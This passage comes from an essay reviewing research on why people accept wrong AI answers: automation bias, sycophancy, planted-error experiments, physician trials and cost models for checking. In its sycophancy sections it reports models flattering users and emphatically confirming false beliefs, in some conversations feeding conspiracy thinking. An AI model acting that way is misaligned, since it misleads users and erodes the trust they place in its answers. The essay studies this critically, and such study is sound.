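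Orderly formatting seems to have a similar effect, though the evidence is older and weaker. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) watched 16 people use two GPT-4 assistants for tasks in PowerPoint and Excel. One imitated ordinary ChatGPT, and the other, SoftAIBot, could also draw on the software's documentation. For PowerPoint, the researchers rated the ChatGPT imitation's instructions 37.5% accurate on average and SoftAIBot's 64.4%. No participant fully completed any task.

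Even so, 14 of the 16 participants assumed that SoftAIBot was correct because its responses were well formatted. The ChatGPT imitation directed one participant to a "Zigzag" option that does not exist in PowerPoint, but the participant kept trusting it. "I [will] doubt myself before doubting AI", this participant said. Ten participants could not match wrong instructions to the menus on their screens, and participants were quick to blame their own inexperience.

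Like the radiologists reading mammograms, these people had contrary evidence in front of them. They checked the instruction by trying it and correctly found that the menu item was missing, but they took this as a sign of their own incompetence. Aviation Today had suggested much the same about pilots.

Today's models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. Khurana and colleagues also had no group that read the same instructions as plain paragraphs, so the study shows how participants explained their trust, which may differ from what caused it. Trust also varied, and nine participants began to doubt the ChatGPT imitation, whose instructions they found vague and hard to apply.

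Research that Mitchell and colleagues review found that people treat the mere presence of citations as a signal of accuracy, as they do a fluent style. Ibrahim and colleagues group citations with structured responses and a confident tone under the label "expert mimicry". A citation in a journal article is fair evidence of care, because the author normally has to do some reading to include it and readers can use it to catch a false claim, but a language model can invent one.

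Human experts hesitate, or say they will have to look something up. Lange observes that AI systems show no such self-doubt, which leaves users with fewer clues when an answer is wrong. In the software study, 13 of the 16 participants were impressed that the assistants always produced a relevant response, unlike Siri or Google. Some newer models do decline questions they are likely to get wrong. If users see always having an answer as a sign of competence, they may think less of these models for being honest.

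### When the model agrees with the user

People who pause over an answer often ask whether it fits what they already think, which is a sensible check with most sources. Jäger describes an argument by the philosopher Katherine Dormandy that if an authority shares a conclusion someone had already reached for their own reasons, the authority's word and those reasons together support the conclusion better than the authority's word alone. She assumes that the two are independent and do not undermine each other.

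Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, so its answer may not be independent of the user's opinion. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that training on human ratings can encourage it. If the user's opinion has shaped the answer, a match between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

A small example shows how weak. A user has hunches about yes-or-no questions, and 60% of them are right. One model ignores the hunches and answers 80% of the questions correctly. Another has the same ability but on half the questions, chosen at random, it simply repeats the hunch. Once a model has agreed, the odds that the hunch is right are

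$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agrees})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agrees})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

For the independent model, the last fraction is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The sycophantic model agrees with 90% of right hunches and 60% of wrong ones, so its fraction is 1.5. These are the results for 1,000 questions, with 600 right hunches and 400 wrong ones.

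| Model | Right hunches it agrees with | Wrong hunches it agrees with | Chance that a hunch is right after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hunch | 480 | 80 | 86% |
| Repeats it half the time | 540 | 240 | 69% |
| Always repeats it | 600 | 400 | 60% |

Agreement from the independent model should raise the user's confidence from 60% to 86%. Agreement from the half-sycophantic model should raise it only to 69%, and agreement from a model that always repeats her hunch should not raise it at all. A user who cannot tell the models apart will be far too confident. The half-sycophantic model will also agree with her on 780 questions, compared with 560 for the independent model, which may make it look like the better one.

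Disagreement from the half-sycophantic model is as informative as disagreement from the independent one. When either contradicts a hunch, the hunch has only a 27% chance of being right. But the independent model contradicts 320 of the 400 wrong hunches, and the half-sycophantic one contradicts only 160. The user gets half as many warnings and has no way to notice that the others are missing. Real sycophancy is unlikely to be random. If it is strongest when users sound surest, the model's agreement is the weakest evidence in the cases where users find it most convincing.

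Defenders of pre-emption warn that people who add their own reasons to an authority's may count the same reason twice. Jäger doubts that this objection applies to human authorities, but it does apply to a sycophantic model, because the user counts her hunch once as her own and again when the model repeats it.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models validated users more often than human judges of the same situations did, and users preferred these models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more.

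### Deference in real conversations

In laboratory studies, researchers choose the questions. Sharma and colleagues examined what people bring to a chatbot on their own, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards. To protect privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's.

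Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

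Sharma and colleagues graded how far each user treated Claude as an authority. At the mild end, a user might write "you're the expert on this". At the severe end, users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The most common role users gave Claude was expert, mentor or adviser. The researchers stress that such deference is not harmful in itself, and that treating a doctor as an authority is usually appropriate.

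The more strongly users deferred, the more often their conversations had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Among those conversations, signs of actual harm were also more common when users deferred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. Only emotional attachment to the model was linked about as strongly to such signs. These are correlations, and a personal crisis could produce both the deference and the harm. One model also graded both from the same transcript, so a single misreading could inflate the link. The grading did contain errors. The second most common role classed as Claude having authority over the user was one in which users required Claude to call them "Master", so the user had the authority.

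Sycophantic validation was the most common way that users' beliefs became distorted, while outright invention played a small part. A user proposed something, Claude endorsed it emphatically with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built on the endorsement. In some conversations, users began by suspecting that someone was watching them and ended up believing in an elaborate conspiracy. The numerical example describes a single question, but in these conversations each agreement became a premise for the next.

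In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average where users showed signs, often including regret, of having judged or acted against their own values. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less accommodating reply. Still, users cannot mark an answer down for a false claim they have come to believe.

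Developers use ratings like these in training, so the preference could influence how models respond. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores candidate replies, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering.

The low rates don't show how often people accept wrong answers, because the study was designed to detect something more dramatic and examined each conversation separately. A tenant who asks one question about her deposit, gets a plausible but wrong answer and acts on it the next morning would probably not show up in the data.

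## Experiments in which people accept wrong answers

To measure how often people accept a wrong answer like the one about the deposit, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Most researchers plant the errors themselves and count how many people accept them. As in the mammography experiment, some of these people might have made the same mistake unaided, so researchers also need to know how people perform without help.

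### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In Study 1, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. It added a short explanation either way.

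People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. They were therefore somewhat able to tell right advice from wrong, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

Participants working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat. People followed four-fifths of the wrong answers, but wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 14 points compared with working alone. Many people make the planted error unaided, so those who agreed with the chatbot would often have been wrong anyway.

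If a chatbot does no harm when nobody consults it, the whole fall of 14.3 points comes from the 52.8% of wrong-answer puzzles on which people opened the chat, a loss of about 27 points on those puzzles. People accepted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they read, and by this rough estimate, they lost a right answer they would otherwise have reached in about 27 of those 100 cases.

The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. At the end, those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

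### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, which had 485 participants, Shaw and Nave gave about half of them 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they liked. The timer hurt people's reasoning. On one puzzle that everybody had to solve without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with the timer and 46.9% without it. But the timer didn't make people rely on the chatbot more. Hurried participants opened the chat slightly less often than the others and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% compared with 74.6%).

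Time pressure affected regular users less when the chatbot was right. Hurried participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles it got right and 12.1% of those it got wrong.

Study 3 tested whether people take more care when they have a reason to. Just over half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who received neither these rewards nor the feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%. General suspicion would have made them follow fewer right answers, so these participants were better at telling good advice from bad.

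The accuracy figures are less encouraging.

| Participants | Correct when working alone | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback raised accuracy by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong and by 22 points when people worked alone. Compared with working alone, using a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points for unpaid participants and about 19 for paid ones, probably because the paid ones had more right answers to lose. That difference could be chance, because the figures for working alone rest on a single puzzle per person in Study 3. Still, nothing in the table suggests that pay and feedback protected people from the effect of a wrong chatbot. Paid participants did better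 with a wrong chatbot mainly because they were more accurate overall.

The same participants received both the pay and the feedback, so the study cannot separate their effects. When Jones and colleagues varied only the feedback, an always-wrong model persuaded 48% of people without feedback and 21% with it. Feedback may therefore account for much of the improvement in Study 3.

### Surrender and offloading

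Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3 that operates outside the head. A person who offloads still uses System 2 to decide what to do with the AI's output, while a person who surrenders adopts the output without deliberating.

To measure surrender and offloading, Shaw and Nave pooled their studies, which had 1,372 participants in total, including a small extra online sample. They looked at every case in which someone opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. In 73.2% of these cases, the person gave the chatbot's answer, which they counted as surrender. In 19.7%, the person rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, which they counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

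Pay and feedback reduced surrender to 57.9% and raised offloading to 37.1%. Under time pressure, offloading fell to 6.2% and failed resistance rose to 13.8%. Hurried people resisted almost as often as unhurried ones but were right less often, perhaps partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

These labels go beyond the data, because final answers do not show how people reached them. Someone who thought hard about the bat and ball, settled on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. Someone who distrusted the chatbot and did the sum herself would still count as having offloaded. The 73.2% is best read as the share of wrong chatbot answers that people accepted, for whatever reason.

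Participants who reported more trust in AI followed wrong advice more often. Those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, followed it less often. Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were the best at resisting a persuasive model.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how having an AI answer available affects whether people choose to leave a question unanswered. Shaw and Nave did not measure this. Outside the laboratory, leaving a question unanswered is often the safest choice, since a tenant who realizes she doesn't know the answer will probably ask somebody before she writes to her landlord.

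A total of 3,132 people took part in five experiments. The researchers asked everyone the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

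In Study 1a, participants could send each question to the model. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced the live model with wrong answers it had already written. The share of "I don't know" responses, including blanks, fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

Studies 2 to 4 added financial incentives for some participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In Study 3, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines.

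| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

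When no money was at stake, the number of right answers fell by more than half, so people must have dropped answers that they knew or could have guessed. If the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge, they would have replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers and kept their right ones. The scoring may have exaggerated the drop slightly, because the answer key accepted vague answers. On a question about which vehicle a character drives, "a car" counted as correct, while a participant who copied the model's "Fiat 500" was marked wrong.

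In Study 2, Marcoccia and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people without AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI reported an average of 75.9 but were right only 10% of the time, so they greatly overestimated their accuracy.

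Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three studies that tested the second part found support for it. In Study 3, for example, money raised "I don't know" responses by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Money had a clear effect on people without AI only in Study 3.

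Money led participants in Study 3 to rely on the AI less. They asked for its advice on 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.27 when it was not. Their accuracy rose, but they still answered far more often than was in their interest. Under the payment terms in Study 2, a participant who typed "I don't know" for all six questions would have lost nothing, while the average participant would have lost about 8 cents without AI and about 38 cents with it.

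Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know this. Most people have found that chatbots answer questions about films well, and this expectation is more justified with newer models. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three got the question about the vehicle wrong but were often right on the others. The experiments show that people almost stop declining to answer when they are given a ready answer. They do not show how much of this is a mistake, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right.

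### Physicians trained to question AI

Physicians, unlike people answering film trivia, have good reason to be careful and training to fall back on. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

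Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly selected 22 physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, while the other 22 received unaltered recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to use ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

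Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the participants' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

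Performance on the flawed cases probably suffered more than these averages show. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, a 14-point average gap across all six implies a gap of about 28 points on the three flawed ones.

Although all the physicians had been trained, those given flawed recommendations did worse than those given sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped. It also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it does not rule out that both groups did better than they would have done alone.

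In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 physicians who had also had AI training. This time everybody received errors in three of the six cases, and half of the participants also saw ratings of how accurate the recommendations were likely to be. Those who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher than the others, who had evidently missed errors they could have caught.

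Medical training may protect people more than a course on AI does. *Automation Bias in Mammography* found that experience reduced radiologists' errors without eliminating them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which 20 radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias among the more advanced residents were about a tenth of those among the others, but with so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

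### Planted errors and real ones

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, Step 3.5 Flash was wrong nearly every time, and the first group of physicians given flawed advice saw errors in half of their cases. Current models make mistakes far less often on questions like these. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o, now an old model, to get the puzzles wrong. How much a chatbot helps or harms people overall depends on how often it errs, so the average effects in these experiments are weak evidence of how chatbots affect ordinary users today.

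The share of wrong answers that people accept is a better guide, although it too could change as errors become rarer. A user who sees a mistake in every hundredth answer has fewer chances to become suspicious than one who sees a mistake in every second answer, and the research on complacency found that people watch a reliable system less closely. People may therefore accept a larger share of the errors that today's models still make than they accepted in these experiments.

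Two other features of the experiments may make them overstate how often people accept wrong answers. The researchers picked errors that people would find hard to spot, such as the tempting answers to trick puzzles, and some real errors are more obvious. The stakes were also small. The participants risked cents, and the physicians' patients were fictional. Since 10 or 20 cents was enough to make people more careful, a larger sum, such as a month's rent, might have a stronger effect, but none of these experiments offered that much.

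### Mistakes people would have made anyway

Researchers can avoid the problem of planted errors by studying the errors a model makes on its own. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) did this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, with 13 family physicians in Madrid who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. Pinilla works for the company that makes the assistant.

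The assistant also ran during the other 120 consultations, but its output was hidden from the physician, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its suggestion. The cases were deliberately hard, and the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in more than a third of consultations in each group. The physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when it was visible and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden.

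The difference of about 17 points between visible and hidden suggestions is a better estimate of overreliance than the 56.9%, though with so few consultations it was not statistically significant. Most of the 56.9% may be shared error, since a confusing case can mislead both physicians and models. Like Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the study suggests that far fewer people are misled by a wrong answer than agree with it.

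After adjustment, the physicians included the correct diagnosis among up to three suggestions in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. The benefit came from the harder cases. On the easiest quarter, the assistant appeared to lower accuracy by about 8 points. That figure is uncertain because the researchers defined an easy case as one that unassisted physicians had got right, which partly selects cases where those physicians were lucky.

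In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered the same cases with and without a language model. They were right 70.8% of the time unaided and 82.6% of the time with the model. When a physician had been right alone and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%) and abandoned it in the remaining cases.

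Physicians were more likely to follow the model's advice when it came with a citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, they held on to a correct answer 92% of the time if the model gave no supporting citation and 35% of the time if it gave one. They accepted good advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% of the time without. These figures come from sorting the model's answers by whether they had support, so the cases in the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the drop in correct answers is large, and it fits the earlier evidence that people treat a citation as a sign of accuracy.

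### What people do while they accept an error

All of these experiments compare people's answers with a key, so they cannot show what people were doing just before they submitted a wrong answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people, mostly students, as they worked with a model based on GPT-4.

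Participants did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. They ranked 15 items by their survival value on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article of about 700 words, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the model to include errors in its help. In the article, for instance, it changed the purpose of sneezing from flushing out particles to flushing out cells. The researchers measured overreliance mainly by how many of these errors remained in the participant's final text or, for the survival task, by how much worse the ranking was with the model than without it.

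A program then cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar ones, and checked which groups came mostly from people with high or low scores. Five patterns stood out.

- In the trip task, people who overrelied pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left it unedited. Those who did not pasted one to three times and often revised the text afterwards.
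- In the article and trip tasks, some people began by reading the task itself. None of the groups with high overreliance showed this pattern.
- In the survival task, people who overrelied went back to the model for each item they ranked, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read its reply once and then did the ranking themselves.
- In the article task, people who overrelied scrolled quickly to a prominent place on the page and moved a large block of text. Others placed the cursor carefully and changed words.
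- In the survival task, some people who overrelied paused for a long time and then typed a question to the model.

The first and fourth patterns partly result from how overreliance was scored. If a paragraph contains a false admission price, a person who pastes the whole paragraph keeps the false price, so people who paste more will score higher for overreliance whatever they are thinking. The conditions also encouraged haste. Liu and colleagues set the time limits so that people would need the model's help, and told participants to use it. They stress that the patterns are correlations, and that they had too little data to build a program that could predict overreliance.

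Reading the task first is a more promising sign because it happens before the model produces anything. Several of the careful participants said they had an outline or an idea of their own before they turned to the model, which gave them something to compare its text with. However, people who already knew more about a subject would find it easier to form an outline.

In the last pattern, participants accepted errors despite having doubts. One asked the model, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another disagreed with its ranking, discussed the reasons with it and reported that "it convinced me". The researchers had told the model to defend its errors, whereas an ordinary chatbot might have changed its answer. Still, the participants raised their doubts with the model itself even though a search engine was available in the same half of the screen.

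## When skipping the check is reasonable

Researchers planted most of the errors in these experiments, so a check would often have caught one. Outside the laboratory, most of a good model's answers are right, and someone who looked up every sentence a chatbot wrote would lose most of the benefit of asking it. Whether skipping a check is a mistake depends on how much time and effort the check takes and how much harm it would prevent.

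### A rule for when to check

The decision involves four quantities:

- $e$, the error rate, is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- $d$ is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one.
- $L$ is the loss from acting on a wrong answer.
- $c$ is the cost of the check.

A user who never checks loses $eL$ per answer on average. A user who checks pays $c$ every time and still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which costs $e(1-d)L$ on average. Checking is the cheaper policy when $c + e(1-d)L < eL$, which simplifies to

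$$e \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a language model how to treat an item in a client's tax return. The model gets 2% of such questions wrong, and a wrong answer leads to $10,000 in penalties. Looking up the official guidance takes $20 worth of her time and exposes half of the errors. Checking saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $100 on average, which is more than the $20 it costs, so she should check.

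Suppose the client pays most of the penalty and the bookkeeper loses only $500. The check still costs her $20 but saves her only $5 on average, so she has no financial reason to make it. If she bears the full loss but uses a better model, with an error rate of 0.2%, a check saves her $10 on average, which is still less than it costs.

| Situation | Average saving to the bookkeeper | Average saving to everyone | Cost of the check |
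|---|---|---|---|
| 2% error rate, she bears the full loss | $100 | $100 | $20 |
| 2% error rate, she bears $500 of the loss | $5 | $100 | $20 |
| 0.2% error rate, she bears the full loss | $10 | $10 | $20 |

An observer would see the bookkeeper accept answers without checking them in both of the last two situations. But oversight fails only in the one where she bears $500 of the loss, because a $20 check would have saved her and her client $100 between them. With the better model, skipping the check leaves everyone better off. Over 1,000 answers, she can expect two errors, which cost $20,000 in total. Checking every answer would also cost $20,000 and would still miss one $10,000 error, for a total of $30,000.

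The rule implies that a check pays when the model's error rate exceeds $c/(dL)$. This threshold is 0.4% when the bookkeeper bears the full loss and 8% when she bears $500. If the error rate is between those figures, a bookkeeper who considers only her own money will skip checks that she and her client would jointly want.

The rule rests on several assumptions:

- The bookkeeper knows the error rate and how good her check is.
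- She cares about losses in proportion to their size. If a $10,000 penalty would bankrupt her, she should check at lower error rates.
- Catching an error prevents the whole loss, and correcting it costs nothing.
- A check never leads her to reject a right answer.
- Each answer stands alone, so a check tells her nothing about the next answer or about anyone else's.
- Her only choice is between checking the answer and acting on it unchecked.

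### Choosing which answers to check

A user need not check every answer equally thoroughly. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a reviewer who first gets a rough score for each answer and can then accept it, reject it or run a thorough check that takes more resources. Under the best policy, the reviewer accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those that score below a lower one and runs the thorough check only on those in between.

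If the score is the probability that the answer is right, the thresholds are easy to work out. Suppose a check costs the bookkeeper $20 and catches every error, accepting a wrong answer costs $10,000, and rejecting a right one costs $100 because she has to do the work herself. She should accept answers that are more than 99.8% likely to be right, reject those that are less than 20% likely, and check the rest. The upper threshold is high because accepting a wrong answer costs 500 times as much as a check.

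With agents, it also matters when the user checks. An agent that makes a mistake in 2% of steps has a 45% chance of making at least one in a 30-step task. If it goes wrong at step 3 and the user looks only at the end, the remaining 27 steps may be wasted. But stopping to check every step may take longer than doing the task by hand.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks to minimise expected total time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, these intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The model minimises only time, so it would need another term for steps that do harm before anyone can undo them, such as sending an email.

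### The case for deference

The bookkeeper's second model made so few errors that checking its answers wasted money. As models improve, more of their answers will not be worth checking, and a user who still checks them all is being inefficient.

False alarms, which the basic rule leaves out, strengthen the case for deference. Suppose the bookkeeper's check flags 5% of right answers as wrong. Among 1,000 answers from the better model, it will catch one of the two errors and raise about 50 false alarms. If she trusts the check, she'll replace about 50 right answers to correct one wrong one. If she investigates each alarm, that takes extra work.

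A user's own opinion is often a check of this kind. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which follow no pattern. If all of a system's errors are random, people do best to follow it every time if it is more accurate than they are, and never if it is less accurate. They mention an automated system that is right 99% of the time, used by a person who is right 50% of the time. Trying to choose which of the system's answers to follow would only lower that person's accuracy.

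Even Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be optimal when the system is statistically superior. Their own data support the point. In their first study, accuracy was 45.8% without the chatbot, 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right on a share $q$ of the puzzles, and people consult and follow it as often as they did in the study, access to it improves accuracy when

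$$71.0\,q + 31.5\,(1-q) > 45.8$$

$$q > \frac{45.8 - 31.5}{71.0 - 31.5} \approx 0.36$$

The chatbot therefore helped overall as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. It was right on about half, so participants who had it answered roughly 51% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would have produced 69% accuracy.

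The break-even point depends on how well people do alone. In the third study, participants who received pay and feedback were 64.2% accurate unaided, and the same calculation puts their break-even point at about 53%. The calculation assumes that people would accept the same share of answers from a chatbot whether it was nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which is unlikely. It also counts every puzzle equally, whereas one wrong answer about a tax return may outweigh many right ones.

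### Human–AI teams in older and newer studies

If deference is often reasonable, people who have the final say should sometimes do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported differences as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

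On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone ($g$ = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI ($g$ = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate ($g$ = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was right 73% of the time on its own. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was again right 73% of the time on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

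The hotel review results support deference and the bird results support human judgement, but neither shows that looking something up is a waste of time. A bookkeeper who opens the tax guidance has much better evidence than someone judging a hotel review, who has little to go on except a hunch. The losses were also confined to tasks in which people chose between set options. In tasks such as writing, the average effect was positive ($g$ = 0.19), though not statistically significant.

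Most of the period Vaccaro and colleagues covered was before ChatGPT. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reports an early trial with a language model, conducted in late 2023. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources, though the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

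The physicians with GPT-4 may have rejected good advice or failed to give the model all the relevant details of a case. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the trial suggests that physicians can lose more by underusing a model than by trusting it too much.

Later studies found more benefit. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a subsequent trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care, and more recent evidence that gains may depend on training or on how physicians and the model work together. The 46 physicians who answered the same cases with and without a model were more accurate with it. In the simulated consultations in Madrid, physicians agreed with a right suggestion from the assistant in 39% of all consultations when it was hidden and 52% when they could see it. Agreement with wrong suggestions rose less, from 16% to 21%.

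The Madrid physicians performed about as well with the assistant as the assistant did alone, though that comparison was exploratory and imprecise. Still, the newer studies make it hard to argue that physicians would generally be safer without a model.

### Losses that fall on other people

Average accuracy does not show who bears the losses from errors. Many people are in the same position as the bookkeeper who bears $500 of a $10,000 loss, such as a lawyer whose client loses the case or a programmer whose customers lose their data. Each may reasonably skip a check and still do harm that a quick check would have prevented.

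Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) built a mathematical model of this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the AI and check the result. The worker weighs success against effort and chooses what is best for himself. His employer also cares about success but has more to lose from failure.

In their illustrative example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer. A worker who needs 2.5 units of effort to do a task by hand, and who is so poor at spotting AI errors that checking isn't worthwhile for him, gains by handing the task over. He loses 1.4 units from the lower success rate but saves 2.5 units of effort, a net gain of 1.1. The employer loses 2.6 units from the additional failures and recovers only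 0.75 from the reduced workload, a net loss of 1.85.

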